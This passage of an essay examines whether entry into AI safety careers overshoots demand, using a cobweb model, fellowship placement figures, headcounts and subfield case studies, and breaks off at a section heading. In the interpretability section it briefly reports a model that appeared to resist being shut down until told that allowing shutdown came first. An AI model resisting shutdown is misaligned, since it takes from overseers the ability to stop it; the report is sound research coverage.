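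Suppose work done after that point is worthless. If that point has not already come, the chance that a six-year delay still leaves time for useful work is 41/91, or about 45%. A PhD would then be worth the delay if it made the person's later work about 2.2 times as valuable, and Lawsen thought a good or bad personal fit could easily make that much difference. Research done during the PhD reduces the increase needed, because a doctoral student is closer to a junior researcher than to someone taking classes.

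If the chance of still being in time after a PhD is p, the PhD has to make later work 1/p times as valuable to be worthwhile. At 20%, that means five times as valuable, which is a high bar. One reader told Lawsen that forecasts had been getting shorter, so fewer people should be doing PhDs than before, even if personal fit still decided which ones. This seems right, because a change in timelines alters the best number of PhDs for the field even if fit matters more than timelines for each individual.

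If people decide whether to start a PhD based on personal fit, entry depends little on conditions in the field, so d and r are both small. If they decide based on timelines, the same piece of AI news can move hundreds of people in the same direction. This shared shock to entry could produce a crowded or empty cohort six years later, even without an earlier shortage.

PhD students also have more ways to react than the simple model allows. According to the post in favor, applying takes a few days to a few weeks, and someone with an offer can wait until September to decide. Students can also leave when a better job comes up. The critic thinks far more of them should quit, but says quitting is hard because it feels like failure. The training lag is still long for people who stay for the whole degree.

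### A shortage that stays in the news

The third premise is the weakest part of the case for a cobweb in AI safety. Donors and companies pay for most of the work, and neither has to lower pay when more newcomers apply. A nonprofit usually sets a stipend for the year and then chooses among applicants. An AI company's salaries depend on competition for everyone who can build AI systems, which a few hundred extra safety researchers hardly affect.

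In the equations, b is then close to zero. If pay stays at a fixed level W, entry is

L(t) = c + d·W

The previous cohort no longer appears in the equation, so r is zero and there can be no cycle. Entry can still differ from demand, though. If the fixed signal draws in 200 qualified people per training lag and employers create 120 posts, 80 people are left without a post each time. If none of them gave up, 240 would be waiting after three lags, and the next cohort would still be 200 people.

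Published advice can have the same effect, because a message about a shortage doesn't have to change when the shortage ends, as a price would. MATS called AI safety one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges in its call for winter 2027 fellows, and used the same term in its advertisement for research managers in October 2026. Yet in interviews in late 2025, MATS found that employers were extremely selective and that promising candidates could not get in. Both can be true if employers lack senior people and turn away beginners, but a beginner who reads only about the shortage will think that the field is short of people like them.

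A programme's success rate can also mislead, because it covers only people the programme accepted. According to MATS, 75% of people who completed its fellowship before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. If applications doubled and places stayed the same, that figure might not change, although an applicant's chance of getting in would halve.

Rejection is a signal too, however. When pay can't fall, the chance of getting a post can. If J posts are available and L people want them, each has a chance of J/L, so 10% more people means about 9% less chance for everyone. Suppose that each 1% fall in the chance of a post reduces the next cohort by ε%. For small changes,

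r = ε

A queue can therefore produce a cobweb even with fixed salaries. If a 10% fall in the chance of getting a job deters 5% of entrants, r is 0.5 and the swings die out. The swings grow only if the number of entrants changes by a larger percentage than the chance of getting a job.

Some people learn about the queue sooner than others, though. Fellowship applicants get their results within months, and some write about them. Garg mentions applying for short-term AI safety jobs for several months, mostly without success. A second-year PhD student doesn't get such results until much later, unless older students share theirs. Publishing acceptance rates would help, but a low rate can also make a programme look prestigious and attract more people.

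Funders may even respond to a surplus of strong applicants by paying for more training places, so crowding at one stage increases the number of people who reach the next. This resembles the NIH grants that created more trainees than permanent jobs. In autumn 2026, MATS moved to three fellowships a year to expand capacity. More training places help if employers can grow as well. Otherwise, people wait for a job after the fellowship instead of waiting to get into it.

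The third premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Crowding lowers people's chances, but it may not change pay or advice for years, and people outside the field see those signals first.

### Engineers who can switch

Workers weakened the cobweb in American engineering by moving quickly in and out of the field, and moving in and out of AI safety may be even easier. Machine-learning engineers who build ordinary AI products already have many of the skills that safety teams need. If they later left safety work, their old employers, or similar ones, would usually hire them.

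People who switch to other work can still contribute to safety. The *AI safety researcher career review* notes that people who understand the problem can be useful on AI teams that don't focus on it, especially if they become managers. It also describes Catherine Olsson, who began a PhD on computational models of human vision, decided to work on AI safety directly and got a job at OpenAI.

An engineer who can run experiments is not necessarily a substitute for a research lead. If learning to choose good problems takes five years, a shortage of research leads will last about that long, however many engineers are available. Each subfield (a specialism within AI safety with its own skills and employers) can also have its own shortage. A machine-learning engineer who could join an interpretability team next month may know nothing about drafting rules for AI developers.

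Anthropic's Residency is meant to shorten this lag. It requires no background in machine learning, because Anthropic expects senior physicists, mathematicians or founders to know already how to frame a research agenda. Residents study modern AI with a mentor for between six weeks and six months. If this works, a professor from another field can move within months into a role that a new graduate would need a long apprenticeship to fill. The first residents have not finished, so the evidence so far comes mostly from the careers of people who switched to AI earlier. Many senior AI researchers started out in physics, mathematics or neuroscience.

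Immigration rules close some of the quicker routes into AI safety to people from abroad. Anthropic's fellowship for philosophers and lawyers, for example, accepts only people who already have permission to work in the United States, though MATS pays for visas for fellows who need them. A doctorate is one of the easier ways to get that permission, and temporary visa holders earned about 58% of American computer science PhDs in 2024. Some people who need permission to work will therefore do a PhD even if a shorter program would teach them as much.

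Other employers want engineers, so they can leave AI safety easily, but many may not want to because they came to work on a particular problem. People who stay on short grants or wait for the next fellowship keep competing for the same posts. At least one residency, lasting 6 to 24 months, is intended partly for fellowship alumni who can't yet join a leading AI company. Like a biomedical postdoc, such a residency can be valuable and still hide how long people are waiting.

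Technical workers can therefore enter quickly during a shortage but may leave slowly during a glut. The fourth premise fails for experienced engineers but holds better for research leads and for governance specialists whose knowledge is of little use to other employers.

### Would crowding put people off?

People drawn to engineering by the money have a reason to choose another career when pay falls. But many people enter AI safety because they think AI could do enormous harm. If a lower salary or a 1-in-20 chance of a job doesn't deter them, the field will have a steady oversupply of applicants instead of a cycle.

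Crowding may instead put off idealistic people, even if pay stays high. Someone who wants to do the most good should care about how much difference one more person makes, and that falls as a field fills up. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* similarly argues that an AI safety organisation that doesn't hire one committed applicant will usually hire another, whereas a committed person who takes a PhD place may replace a student with no interest in safety.

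People who want to be useful can avoid crowded careers only if they know which ones are crowded. According to *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, there is broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety, yet nearly all the entry programmes are for researchers. A newcomer who wants to be useful and goes by the programmes on offer will apply to become a researcher. If a trusted adviser then said clearly that research was full, many might change direction at once. They would respond strongly to advice (a large d) even though they respond weakly to pay.

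Scarce jobs can also lead more people to start long training. Both of the posts about PhDs recommend doing a PhD as a fallback for people who can't get a job in AI safety, partly because some universities are easier to get into than safety organisations. A glut of job seekers could therefore increase the number of PhD students while fewer people enter the field in other ways.

For example, suppose r = 0.8 and a cohort has 50 people too many. In the simple model, the next cohort is 40 short. If 15 of the 50 start PhDs and finish one training lag later, only 35 extra people compete for jobs in the meantime, which deters 28 newcomers instead of 40. The 15 PhD graduates then enter the job market with the next cohort, which reduces the shortage to 13.

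The PhD has held back part of the glut and released it when there was more room, as a trader does by storing bacon. This makes the swings smaller only if the field is short of people when the PhD students finish. If r is 0.2, the remaining 35 deter only seven newcomers, and the 15 who return from PhDs turn that shortage of seven into a surplus of eight. The glut then lasts for another training lag, and some of the people in it are six years older.

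The fifth premise is therefore the hardest to judge. People motivated by the mission could respond to crowding much less than engineers do, or much more if they trusted reports of it. Experienced people probably respond most predictably, since they have good jobs they can stay in.

### Which entrants fit the model

The three main groups of entrants meet these conditions to different degrees. PhD students come closest to having the long delay a cobweb requires, but they are also the group whose entry may rise when jobs are scarce.

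| Premise | PhD students | Fellows | Mid-career changers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. They choose by present signals | Mostly; they may forecast AI but seldom count other entrants | Yes, but they look only months ahead | Probably, with company pay prominent |
| 2. Training is slow | Yes, about 6.5 years from application | Not for one fellowship; partly for a series | No, often under a year |
| 3. The signal weakens when entrants arrive | Weakly, and the news comes late | Partly; rejections come quickly, but pay and advice may not change | Weakly; pay follows the wider AI market |
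| 4. They cannot move quickly | Partly; they can leave early, but visas tie some down | Depends on their earlier work | No for engineers; partly for others |
| 5. Entry falls when the signal weakens | Unclear; scarce jobs may increase it | Unclear; mission keeps some applying | Probably, since they have other good jobs |

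## Whether AI safety and its subfields have overshot

If AI safety has a cobweb cycle, entry should surge after people hear of a shortage. About one training lag later, the new cohorts should find it harder to get work than earlier ones did. Entry should then fall, and after another lag employers should run short of people again.

Evidence of a cobweb would have to include a surge in entry, a cohort that then struggles, and a later fall in entry. A surge alone could be healthy growth, and a cohort could struggle because of a budget cut. If entry stays high even though people struggle, the field has a steady oversupply rather than a cycle.

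A full cobweb cycle takes more than a decade for PhDs. Someone who heard in 2022 that AI safety was short of researchers could have started an American PhD in September 2023 and would typically finish in 2029. If that cohort turned out to be too large, fewer students would start PhDs, leading to a shortage in about 2036. Nobody can have seen such a cycle yet. Fellowships are much shorter, so several cycles could have happened since MATS began in 2021.

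Fast-growing demand can also hide a large excess of trained people until growth slows. Suppose a field has 20% more trained people than employers need, and nobody else enters. If demand grows by 5% a year, it takes nearly four years to catch up. At 26% a year, roughly the rate for technical AI safety between 2022 and 2025, it takes less than ten months, and few people will have noticed the excess or changed their plans by then.

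A proper test of whether AI safety has overshot would need, for each subfield, the number of applicants each year, the number of vacancies, and the share of each cohort in paid work after a fixed time. The available evidence is a headcount, a few placement figures and a good deal of informed opinion. Each sign of overshoot is therefore graded as "shown" if figures over time establish it, "suggested" if the evidence is indirect or rests on someone's judgement, "absent" if the evidence points the other way, and "unmeasured" if there is too little evidence to tell.

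### Counting the people in the field

The most detailed headcount comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese had previously estimated that 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2025 are about 600 and 500, so the total rose from 400 to 1,100, or by about 40% a year.

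To get these figures, McAleese listed every relevant organisation he could find and made an intuitive guess at the number of full-time staff in each, based on its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The figures leave out people who work on AI safety in ordinary university departments or in companies that don't describe themselves as working on AI safety.

Readers thought some of the list's figures were too low and others too high. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30. The list counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true technical count for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than the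 listed one, which would make it 900 to 1,200.

Some of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations. But 243 of the 604 technical workers McAleese counts as active in 2025 are at organisations that opened in 2023 or later, so much of the growth must be real.

A more serious weakness for detecting a cobweb is that McAleese gives each organisation its present size in every year since it opened, so DeepMind appears to have 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. An organisation that doubled its staff in 2023 and halved it in 2025 would appear as a flat line. The trend lines, which rise by 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, therefore mostly reflect when organisations opened, and would not show a hiring slump unless employers closed.

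These figures are also from 2025, and the field has changed since. Someone who reviewed the field's hiring data in spring 2026 was still asking for a reliable count for that year.

### More fellows than openings

The same reviewer expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many of the fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of their applicants.

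Acceptance rates make the crowding look worse than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If someone had an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships, their chance of getting into at least one would be 26%. In practice the same strong applicants get several offers, which leaves everyone else with a lower chance. A single year's rate also can't show whether competition is getting worse.

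The number of openings is a better guide to fellows' job prospects after the program. If the field kept growing by 40% a year, employers would add about 440 posts to the 1,100 in the 2025 count. If McAleese missed half the field, there would be 2,200 workers and 880 new posts. Replacing a tenth of the existing workers would bring the total to 1,100 openings, or about one for every two fellows. Some fellows already have jobs or return to a degree, and employers may have expanded faster in 2026 than before, but the gap between fellows and openings is still large given such generous assumptions.

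Published placement rates seem to contradict this. MATS has reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and a rough check of alumni from nine fellowships also found about 80%. If 80% of the 2026 fellows went into AI safety, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year and more than double. The field may be growing that fast, or the average programme may place far fewer people than MATS does. But "working on AI safety" also includes many things other than a permanent job.

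MATS reported that 61% of people who took the extension to its spring 2024 programme were working full time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found work by December 2024. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do this and succeeded.

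The percentages would fit a group of only 18 people, in which each person counts for nearly 6%. That is too few to show a trend, but it does show how a high placement rate can include many people who are still looking for a long-term job. They had still been productive, since 75% had published their results in some form. Anthropic reports that more than 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, which suggests the training was useful but doesn't measure how many found jobs.

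MATS's more recent placement figure is slightly lower, at 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. If 80% of alumni from before 2025 still work in the field and the 2025 fellows make up a quarter of the total, only 60% of the 2025 fellows would be working in it. A cobweb would produce this kind of drop. But the newer fellows have had less time to find work, and the two figures may define the field differently, so this is weak evidence of a cobweb at most.

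People who can't find a job might also take one fellowship after another. A dataset of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships that can lead directly to a job gives some idea of how common this is. In it, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, with 13 counted in both groups. The table covers the five largest programmes. ERA is a research fellowship, and Talos focuses on placing people in AI policy jobs.

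| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

A fifth of ERA's alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS alumni, so people seem to use some programmes as a step towards others. A second fellowship can resemble a second internship before a first job, especially for someone trying out a new subject, so it isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

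The dataset covers perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left AI safety may be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profile, which would make the 80% figure too high. The profiles also include current fellows, who have not had time to take another fellowship. The results are not broken down by year, so they can't show whether more people are repeating fellowships than before.

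Entry into the field as a whole has surged. There seem to be too many beginners, given the number of fellows relative to plausible openings, although part of that excess may come from generous funding for training rather than from people reacting to a shortage. No one has measured whether placement has worsened over time, although MATS's figures hint that it has.

Entry into AI safety has not fallen so far. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, and cleverhack was still adding newly opened programmes to its list in November 2026. However, programmes decide how many people to admit, as American law schools did in the 1960s. A fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants could lose 90% of them and still have more than three applicants for each place. Anyone who counts only fellows could therefore miss a collapse in interest.

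### The surge of concern in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, partly because company chiefs called for a slowdown.

It won't be possible to tell from the next fellows whether this attracted more people to the field. MATS closed applications for its winter cohort three days before Coxon's announcement, and many other winter programmes had closed by October. Any effect should appear first in applications for fellowships later in 2027 and for PhDs that start that autumn. Most of those PhD students will look for jobs in about 2033.

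Many of these applicants would be responding to alarm about AI rather than to a report that employers lacked staff, so a crowded cohort would not by itself indicate a cobweb. Programmes could show whether entry later falls by publishing how many people applied in each round from 2026 onwards.

### Interpretability

Adding up McAleese's entries by category gives a rough size for five subfields in 2025.

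| Subfield | Active organisations | Full-time workers | Workers at organisations opened since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 65 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 111 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 18 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1 |

McAleese gives each organisation only one category on each of two lists, technical and non-technical. All 40 of Anthropic's technical safety researchers therefore count as interpretability researchers, while DeepMind's interpretability team counts as general safety research. The table is precise enough to show that evaluations is much larger than AI security on this measure, but not to track small changes.

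Among AI safety's subfields, interpretability has had the clearest surge. In a July 2025 discussion with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said the subfield had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda thought it was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, and expected it to attract a disproportionate share of newcomers.

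The reasons he gave had little to do with vacancies. The problems are intellectually attractive, and the field has better teaching materials and is easier to enter than newer areas such as AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted. Beginners can learn the basics in about a month, then practise on projects that take a few days and need little computing power. Other researchers point out that interpretability projects have clear goals and quick results, and that the skills are useful for ordinary machine-learning jobs.

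All of this would draw people in even if employers had enough researchers, so it will probably produce a steady oversupply of applicants. It also makes the oversupply less painful, because someone who can't find a job in interpretability can probably find one elsewhere in machine learning.

Nanda also wasn't saying that there were more interpretability researchers than jobs; a subfield can be too popular in his sense even if everyone in it has work. He wanted more talented people in every part of AI safety, including his own, and thought many people exaggerated how easily a researcher could switch subfields. He suggested a more neglected area mainly to people with no strong preference.

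Employers did hire many of the newcomers. More than half of the 122 workers in the table were at organisations that opened in 2023 or 2024, including 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. One person from the MATS extension helped found another of these organisations, Decode Research. But the placement figures combine all subfields, so they don't measure whether interpretability fellows have found it harder to get work as their numbers grew.

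Some training programmes acted on the imbalance early. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move its research away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in governance. Such a change can reduce entry to a subfield even if applicants' interests stay the same. It would fit a cobweb cycle if interpretability fellows had been struggling to find jobs, but a programme may also want a better balance when its fellows are doing well.

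In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up its focus on ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to work out in detail how a model computes its answers. The team would instead choose problems whose solutions directly help make advanced AI safe, and measure its progress with experiments.

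Nanda had explained the thinking to Wiblin in July. He no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably before companies deployed very powerful ones, and simple methods often worked as well as elaborate ones. For example, his team investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down. Reading its written reasoning and varying the instructions was enough to show that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, so they didn't need to examine the numbers inside the model. The resistance disappeared once they made clear that allowing the shutdown came first.

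Crowding did not cause this change in the skills a leading employer wanted, but the change could still hurt people whose training takes years. A student who started a PhD on reverse-engineering in 2022 will typically finish in 2028, more than two years after DeepMind's announcement. Nanda noted that some people were still interpreting small algorithmic tasks, an approach that was popular three years earlier but that he no longer thought very productive. He considered the subfield as a whole about as valuable as before, with less chance of a spectacular success and more chance of a moderate one.

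A count of training projects could show whether entrants have followed. In December 2026, Garg labelled the projects of four mentored programmes (MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp) by research theme. This measures what mentors want to teach, not how many people enter each field, since one project may take several people and another only one. A large number of interpretability projects could also reflect many eager mentors, many future jobs, or both. Showing that entry had fallen would require the same count for earlier years and the number of applicants per project.

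The evidence shows a surge in interpretability and suggests an excess, though the case for an excess rests mainly on the judgement of one well-placed researcher, Nanda. He was also listed first on the DeepMind announcement, so the interview and the announcement are not independent evidence. Neither a fall in entry nor a later shortage has been measured, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic was still offering fellows mentors in interpretability.

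### Evaluations

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. The three specialist organisations on McAleese's list all opened in 2023. By 2025 they had about 100 technical staff, with about 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. That total excludes any evaluators inside AI companies.

In this subfield, the surge began with employers. The first evaluators couldn't have spent five years preparing for jobs at organisations that didn't exist yet, so they must have come from neighbouring work or learned on the job. Apollo grew out of MATS. A subfield that can hire this way has a short training lag, so any shortage should bring people in within months.

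New evaluators could still face a sudden drop in openings, for the same reason biomedical researchers did when the NIH budget stopped growing. To reach 100 staff in two years, the three organisations had to hire about 50 people a year. If they then grew by 20% a year while 10% of their staff left, they would need only about 30 newcomers in the following year. Someone who judged their chances by how many evaluators found jobs in 2023 and 2024 would overestimate them.

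Half of these jobs were also at a single government institute, so one budget decision could cause a funding bust for the whole subfield.

The headcount shows rapid growth in jobs, but it doesn't measure overshoot because it omits the people employers didn't hire, who would make up any glut. Without the number of qualified applicants per post in at least two years, there is no way to tell whether 100 evaluators were too few or whether several hundred others had trained for the same jobs.

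### Governance

Governance work ranges from legal research to drafting rules inside government and negotiating between states. It is hard to establish what advisers and employers have wanted from newcomers. In 2023 they seemed to need researchers who could develop their own agendas, including policy proposals. By 2026, some unpublished evidence suggested that they instead needed experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. There was almost no public information on what governance organisations were trying to hire for.

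Entry into the field has clearly grown. In 2022, McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as a subject. By 2025 there were more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase probably comes from existing policy researchers adopting a newly popular term.

The estimated rise in non-technical staff from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025 looks equally dramatic, but is probably exaggerated. It amounts to 71% a year, while McAleese's trend line rises by about 30%. Working back from 500 people at 30% a year gives about 230 in 2022. Either the earlier estimate left out more than half of them, or the trend line is too flat because it uses organisations' present sizes for earlier years, or both.

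About 223 of these people worked at organisations that McAleese classes as governance, with the rest mainly in research and advocacy. Government bodies created much of the recent demand. The European AI Office, which opened in 2024, had about 50 relevant staff, the UK's AI Security Institute had 25 in governance besides its technical staff, and its American counterpart had 10. These jobs exist because governments decided to regulate or study AI, and a new government could reverse that decision. Demand could rise and fall sharply for reasons unrelated to how many people trained, as demand for engineers has with defense spending.

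Some 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy work, and they probably produce several hundred graduates a year. Even if half of the 500 non-technical workers in McAleese's count changed jobs every year, which is surely an overestimate, turnover would open only 250 positions a year, in addition to those created by growth. That looks like a glut, but many policy fellows go to ministries, parliaments and ordinary think tanks that are not on McAleese's list.

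There is slight evidence that governance fellows move between fellowships while they wait for a job. In the alumni dataset, 13 people had gone directly between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and seven between GovAI and Talos. All four programmes should lead straight to a job. MATS had three links of the same sizes, although it had nearly twice as many profiles as GovAI. Those links were with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, which people commonly do at an earlier stage.

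However, at least a few governance fellowships left places unfilled despite having plenty of applicants. This is some evidence against a surplus of well-prepared people, although places can go unfilled for other reasons. Training is also still expanding. In November 2026, cleverhack added the Longitude DC Intensive, a programme for technical people who want to move into policy.

The figures for governance are weak, but they are enough to show a surge. No one has measured whether it went too far, and the limited evidence is mixed. So far, there is no sign that fewer people are entering the field. Because the largest group of employers depends on legislation, a test for a cobweb would have to compare years in which governments' plans stayed roughly the same.

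### AI security

AI security protects models and the computers that run them from theft and tampering. People have said for years that it has too few workers, and few programmes have tried to fill the shortage, so its situation is nearly the opposite of interpretability's. In a 2023 survey, respondents often named information security experts as a group the field particularly needed. About three years later, nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board were for people with information security skills.

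The job-board figure needs some care because 80,000 Hours chooses which vacancies to list, and a job that requires security skills isn't necessarily a security job. But the figure is consistent with the survey, and the two come from different people at different times.

According to the cobweb model, such a signal should have attracted many people by now. McAleese's list has only 21 people at five AI security organisations, though it leaves out the security staff of the large AI companies, who are probably far more numerous. Training programmes were still very scarce in spring 2026. Some routes have opened since. Anthropic and MATS both offer AI security among their fellowship subjects, and in November 2026 cleverhack added M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

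AI security has not overshot, at least up to 2026. A shortage came first, as the cobweb model requires, but no large surge of entrants followed. If a surge is starting now, most of the people entering will have finished their main training. An experienced security engineer can move into AI within months and return to ordinary security work if the jobs disappear, so any surplus should be small and brief.

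Demand is harder to predict. AI models have become much better at finding weaknesses in software, which could create more work for security staff or let fewer people do the same work. Someone who starts a long security degree because of today's vacancies is implicitly predicting that AI won't shrink demand before they graduate.

### Agent foundations and other theory

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal goal-directed agent would reason and make decisions. It was once a prominent part of AI safety, and its best-known employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). McAleese lists MIRI's technical work as ending in 2024, with ten staff. The non-technical list includes MIRI as an advocacy organisation starting the same year, with five staff.

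That left eight people at three small organisations in 2025. Adding the four theorists at the Alignment Research Center gives twelve, or 2% of technical AI safety staff. Counting individual academics and people on personal grants would raise the number somewhat.

The headcount shows no glut before the subfield's slump, although the last few years alone could suggest one. Even with MIRI at full strength, the subfield had fewer than 20 people on the list. The fall in demand came from outside, when its largest employer changed its strategy. Theorists who had trained for such work may well have struggled to find posts afterwards, but there are no figures on how many there were or what they did next.

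Some researchers believe that too few people now work on theory about ideal agents. They argue that newcomers choose projects with clear goals and quick results, although the most important problems may have neither, and that working on those problems can be miserable. This is opinion, and people who disagree think such theory has little to do with the AI systems that companies build. Vacancy counts can't settle the disagreement, because a shortage of people for unfunded work doesn't show up as unfilled jobs.

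The available figures for agent foundations don't show the surge that would begin a cobweb. No one has measured whether placement has worsened, and the only suggestion of a current shortage comes from people who want more of the work done. If funders came to agree with them, the training lag would matter a great deal, because newcomers may need years to learn to choose good theoretical problems and the surviving organisations have fewer than a dozen people to teach them.

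## Other explanations for crowded applications and unfilled jobs

Candidates for AI safety jobs say the field is crowded, while employers say it is short of people. In 2026, interviewers discussed this with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety and seven people who led organisations or specialised in matching candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. But interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months and employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

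The employers disagreed about how good the applicants were. One hiring manager found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready for the next stage. Another organisation gave work trials to candidates with impressive operations experience, who did surprisingly badly.

Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. But other evidence points the same way. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of writing on the field's hiring. It reports that many posts for generalists, such as program managers and operations staff, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

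A cobweb alone does not predict crowded applications and unfilled jobs at the same time. The basic model has one kind of worker and one kind of job, so at any moment there are either too many workers or too few. During a glut, employers should be able to fill a job within weeks. Two subfields with separate cobwebs could be at opposite points in their cycles, but that wouldn't explain why a single employer has many applicants for a job it can't fill.

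Four other explanations don't assume that entrants overreacted to an earlier shortage. The field may have too few people to train newcomers, or it may offer a few very desirable places that always attract many applicants. Outside events may have changed the number or kind of jobs. Applications may also have become so easy to send that their number no longer shows how many people want a job.

### Too few people to train newcomers

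In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed and why they struggled to hire. MATS chose a range of organisations, including AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up the general impressions they gave, so the result is not a statistical survey. Fewer interviews covered governance than technical work.

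The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost independently from the start. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A three-month fellowship is often too short for a mentor to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

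AI safety has a low absorptive capacity, meaning that existing organisations can supervise and use well only a small number of newcomers in a given period. Rapid growth tends to lower this capacity relative to the number of people who want to join, since experienced people are a small part of a young field. Even if everyone who worked in AI safety in 2022 had stayed, they would have made up only about 36% of the 2025 headcount.

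MATS also asked employers what kinds of researcher they wanted. It distinguishes Iterators, who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, from Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who support other people's work by managing projects or explaining results to policymakers. Employers still mainly wanted Iterators for technical research, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experiments. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the forecasts in its 2024 study had held up.

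Vacancies in 2026 fit the idea that employers have little room for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. It counted a post as entry-level if the title contained a word such as "intern" or "fellow", or if the advertisement required no more than two years' experience. Only 6% of the posts were entry-level, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

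A count of open posts exaggerates the share that are hard to fill, however, because hard-to-fill posts stay listed for longer. In the snapshot, about four posts were open to beginners and 32 had senior titles. If a beginner's post takes one month to fill and a senior post takes six, employers would hire about 48 beginners and 64 senior people in a year. That is a ratio of about four senior hires to three beginners, compared with eight to one in the advertisements.

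A shortage of mentors limits how many juniors a field can train. Suppose there are 100 senior researchers, and each can train two juniors at a time. The field can use only 200 juniors, so if 600 people apply instead of 300, the queue gets longer but the field produces no more research. Training takes four years, after which half of the juniors become seniors and the rest leave. If all 200 juniors start together, the field can't train more than 200 at a time until four years later, when it has 200 seniors who can train 400 juniors.

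Research managers could help sooner. If they let each senior supervise three juniors, the field would gain 100 places at once. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find, even though they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

The time it takes to train a senior can also produce a cycle. Suppose there are 100 seniors and donors will pay for 140, so 40 senior posts are open. Each year, organisations take on one junior for every open senior post. No junior finishes training for four years, so the shortage looks equally bad each year and organisations keep taking on 40 juniors.

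| Year | Seniors | Senior posts | Juniors who start | Juniors in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 open | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 open | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 open | 20 | 140 |
| 6 | 140 | All filled | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 160 | 20 too few | 0 | 60 |
| 8 | 180 | 40 too few | 0 | 20 |
| 9 | 190 | 50 too few | 0 | 0 |

Assuming no seniors leave before year 9, there are then 190 seniors for 140 posts. If 5% leave each year afterwards, the surplus lasts about six years. Organisations hired their last juniors in year 5, so when the next shortage begins, around year 15, new seniors are at least four years away.

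Employers cause this cycle through naive expectations, because they respond to today's open posts without counting the juniors they are already training. Applicants don't cause it, and hundreds of them could apply every year without changing any number in the table. If the number of posts kept growing quickly, the extra seniors might all find work, and the overshoot would never show.

A shortage of mentors does not explain all the evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships reject almost all applicants and still do not fill all their places. If a lack of mentors were the only limit, those places would be full. MATS also found that a few large organisations had enough people to supervise new staff but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

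The supply of research mentors also has little bearing on a special projects post that attracts 670 applicants. For such jobs, organisations often want someone who knows AI safety well and has years of professional experience, but most candidates have only one of the two. Hiring managers disagree about how much the knowledge matters. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks to make the organisation much more efficient. If that is typical, some employers are leaving posts empty when they could hire experienced professionals and teach them what they need to know about AI safety in a month.

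### A contest for a few places

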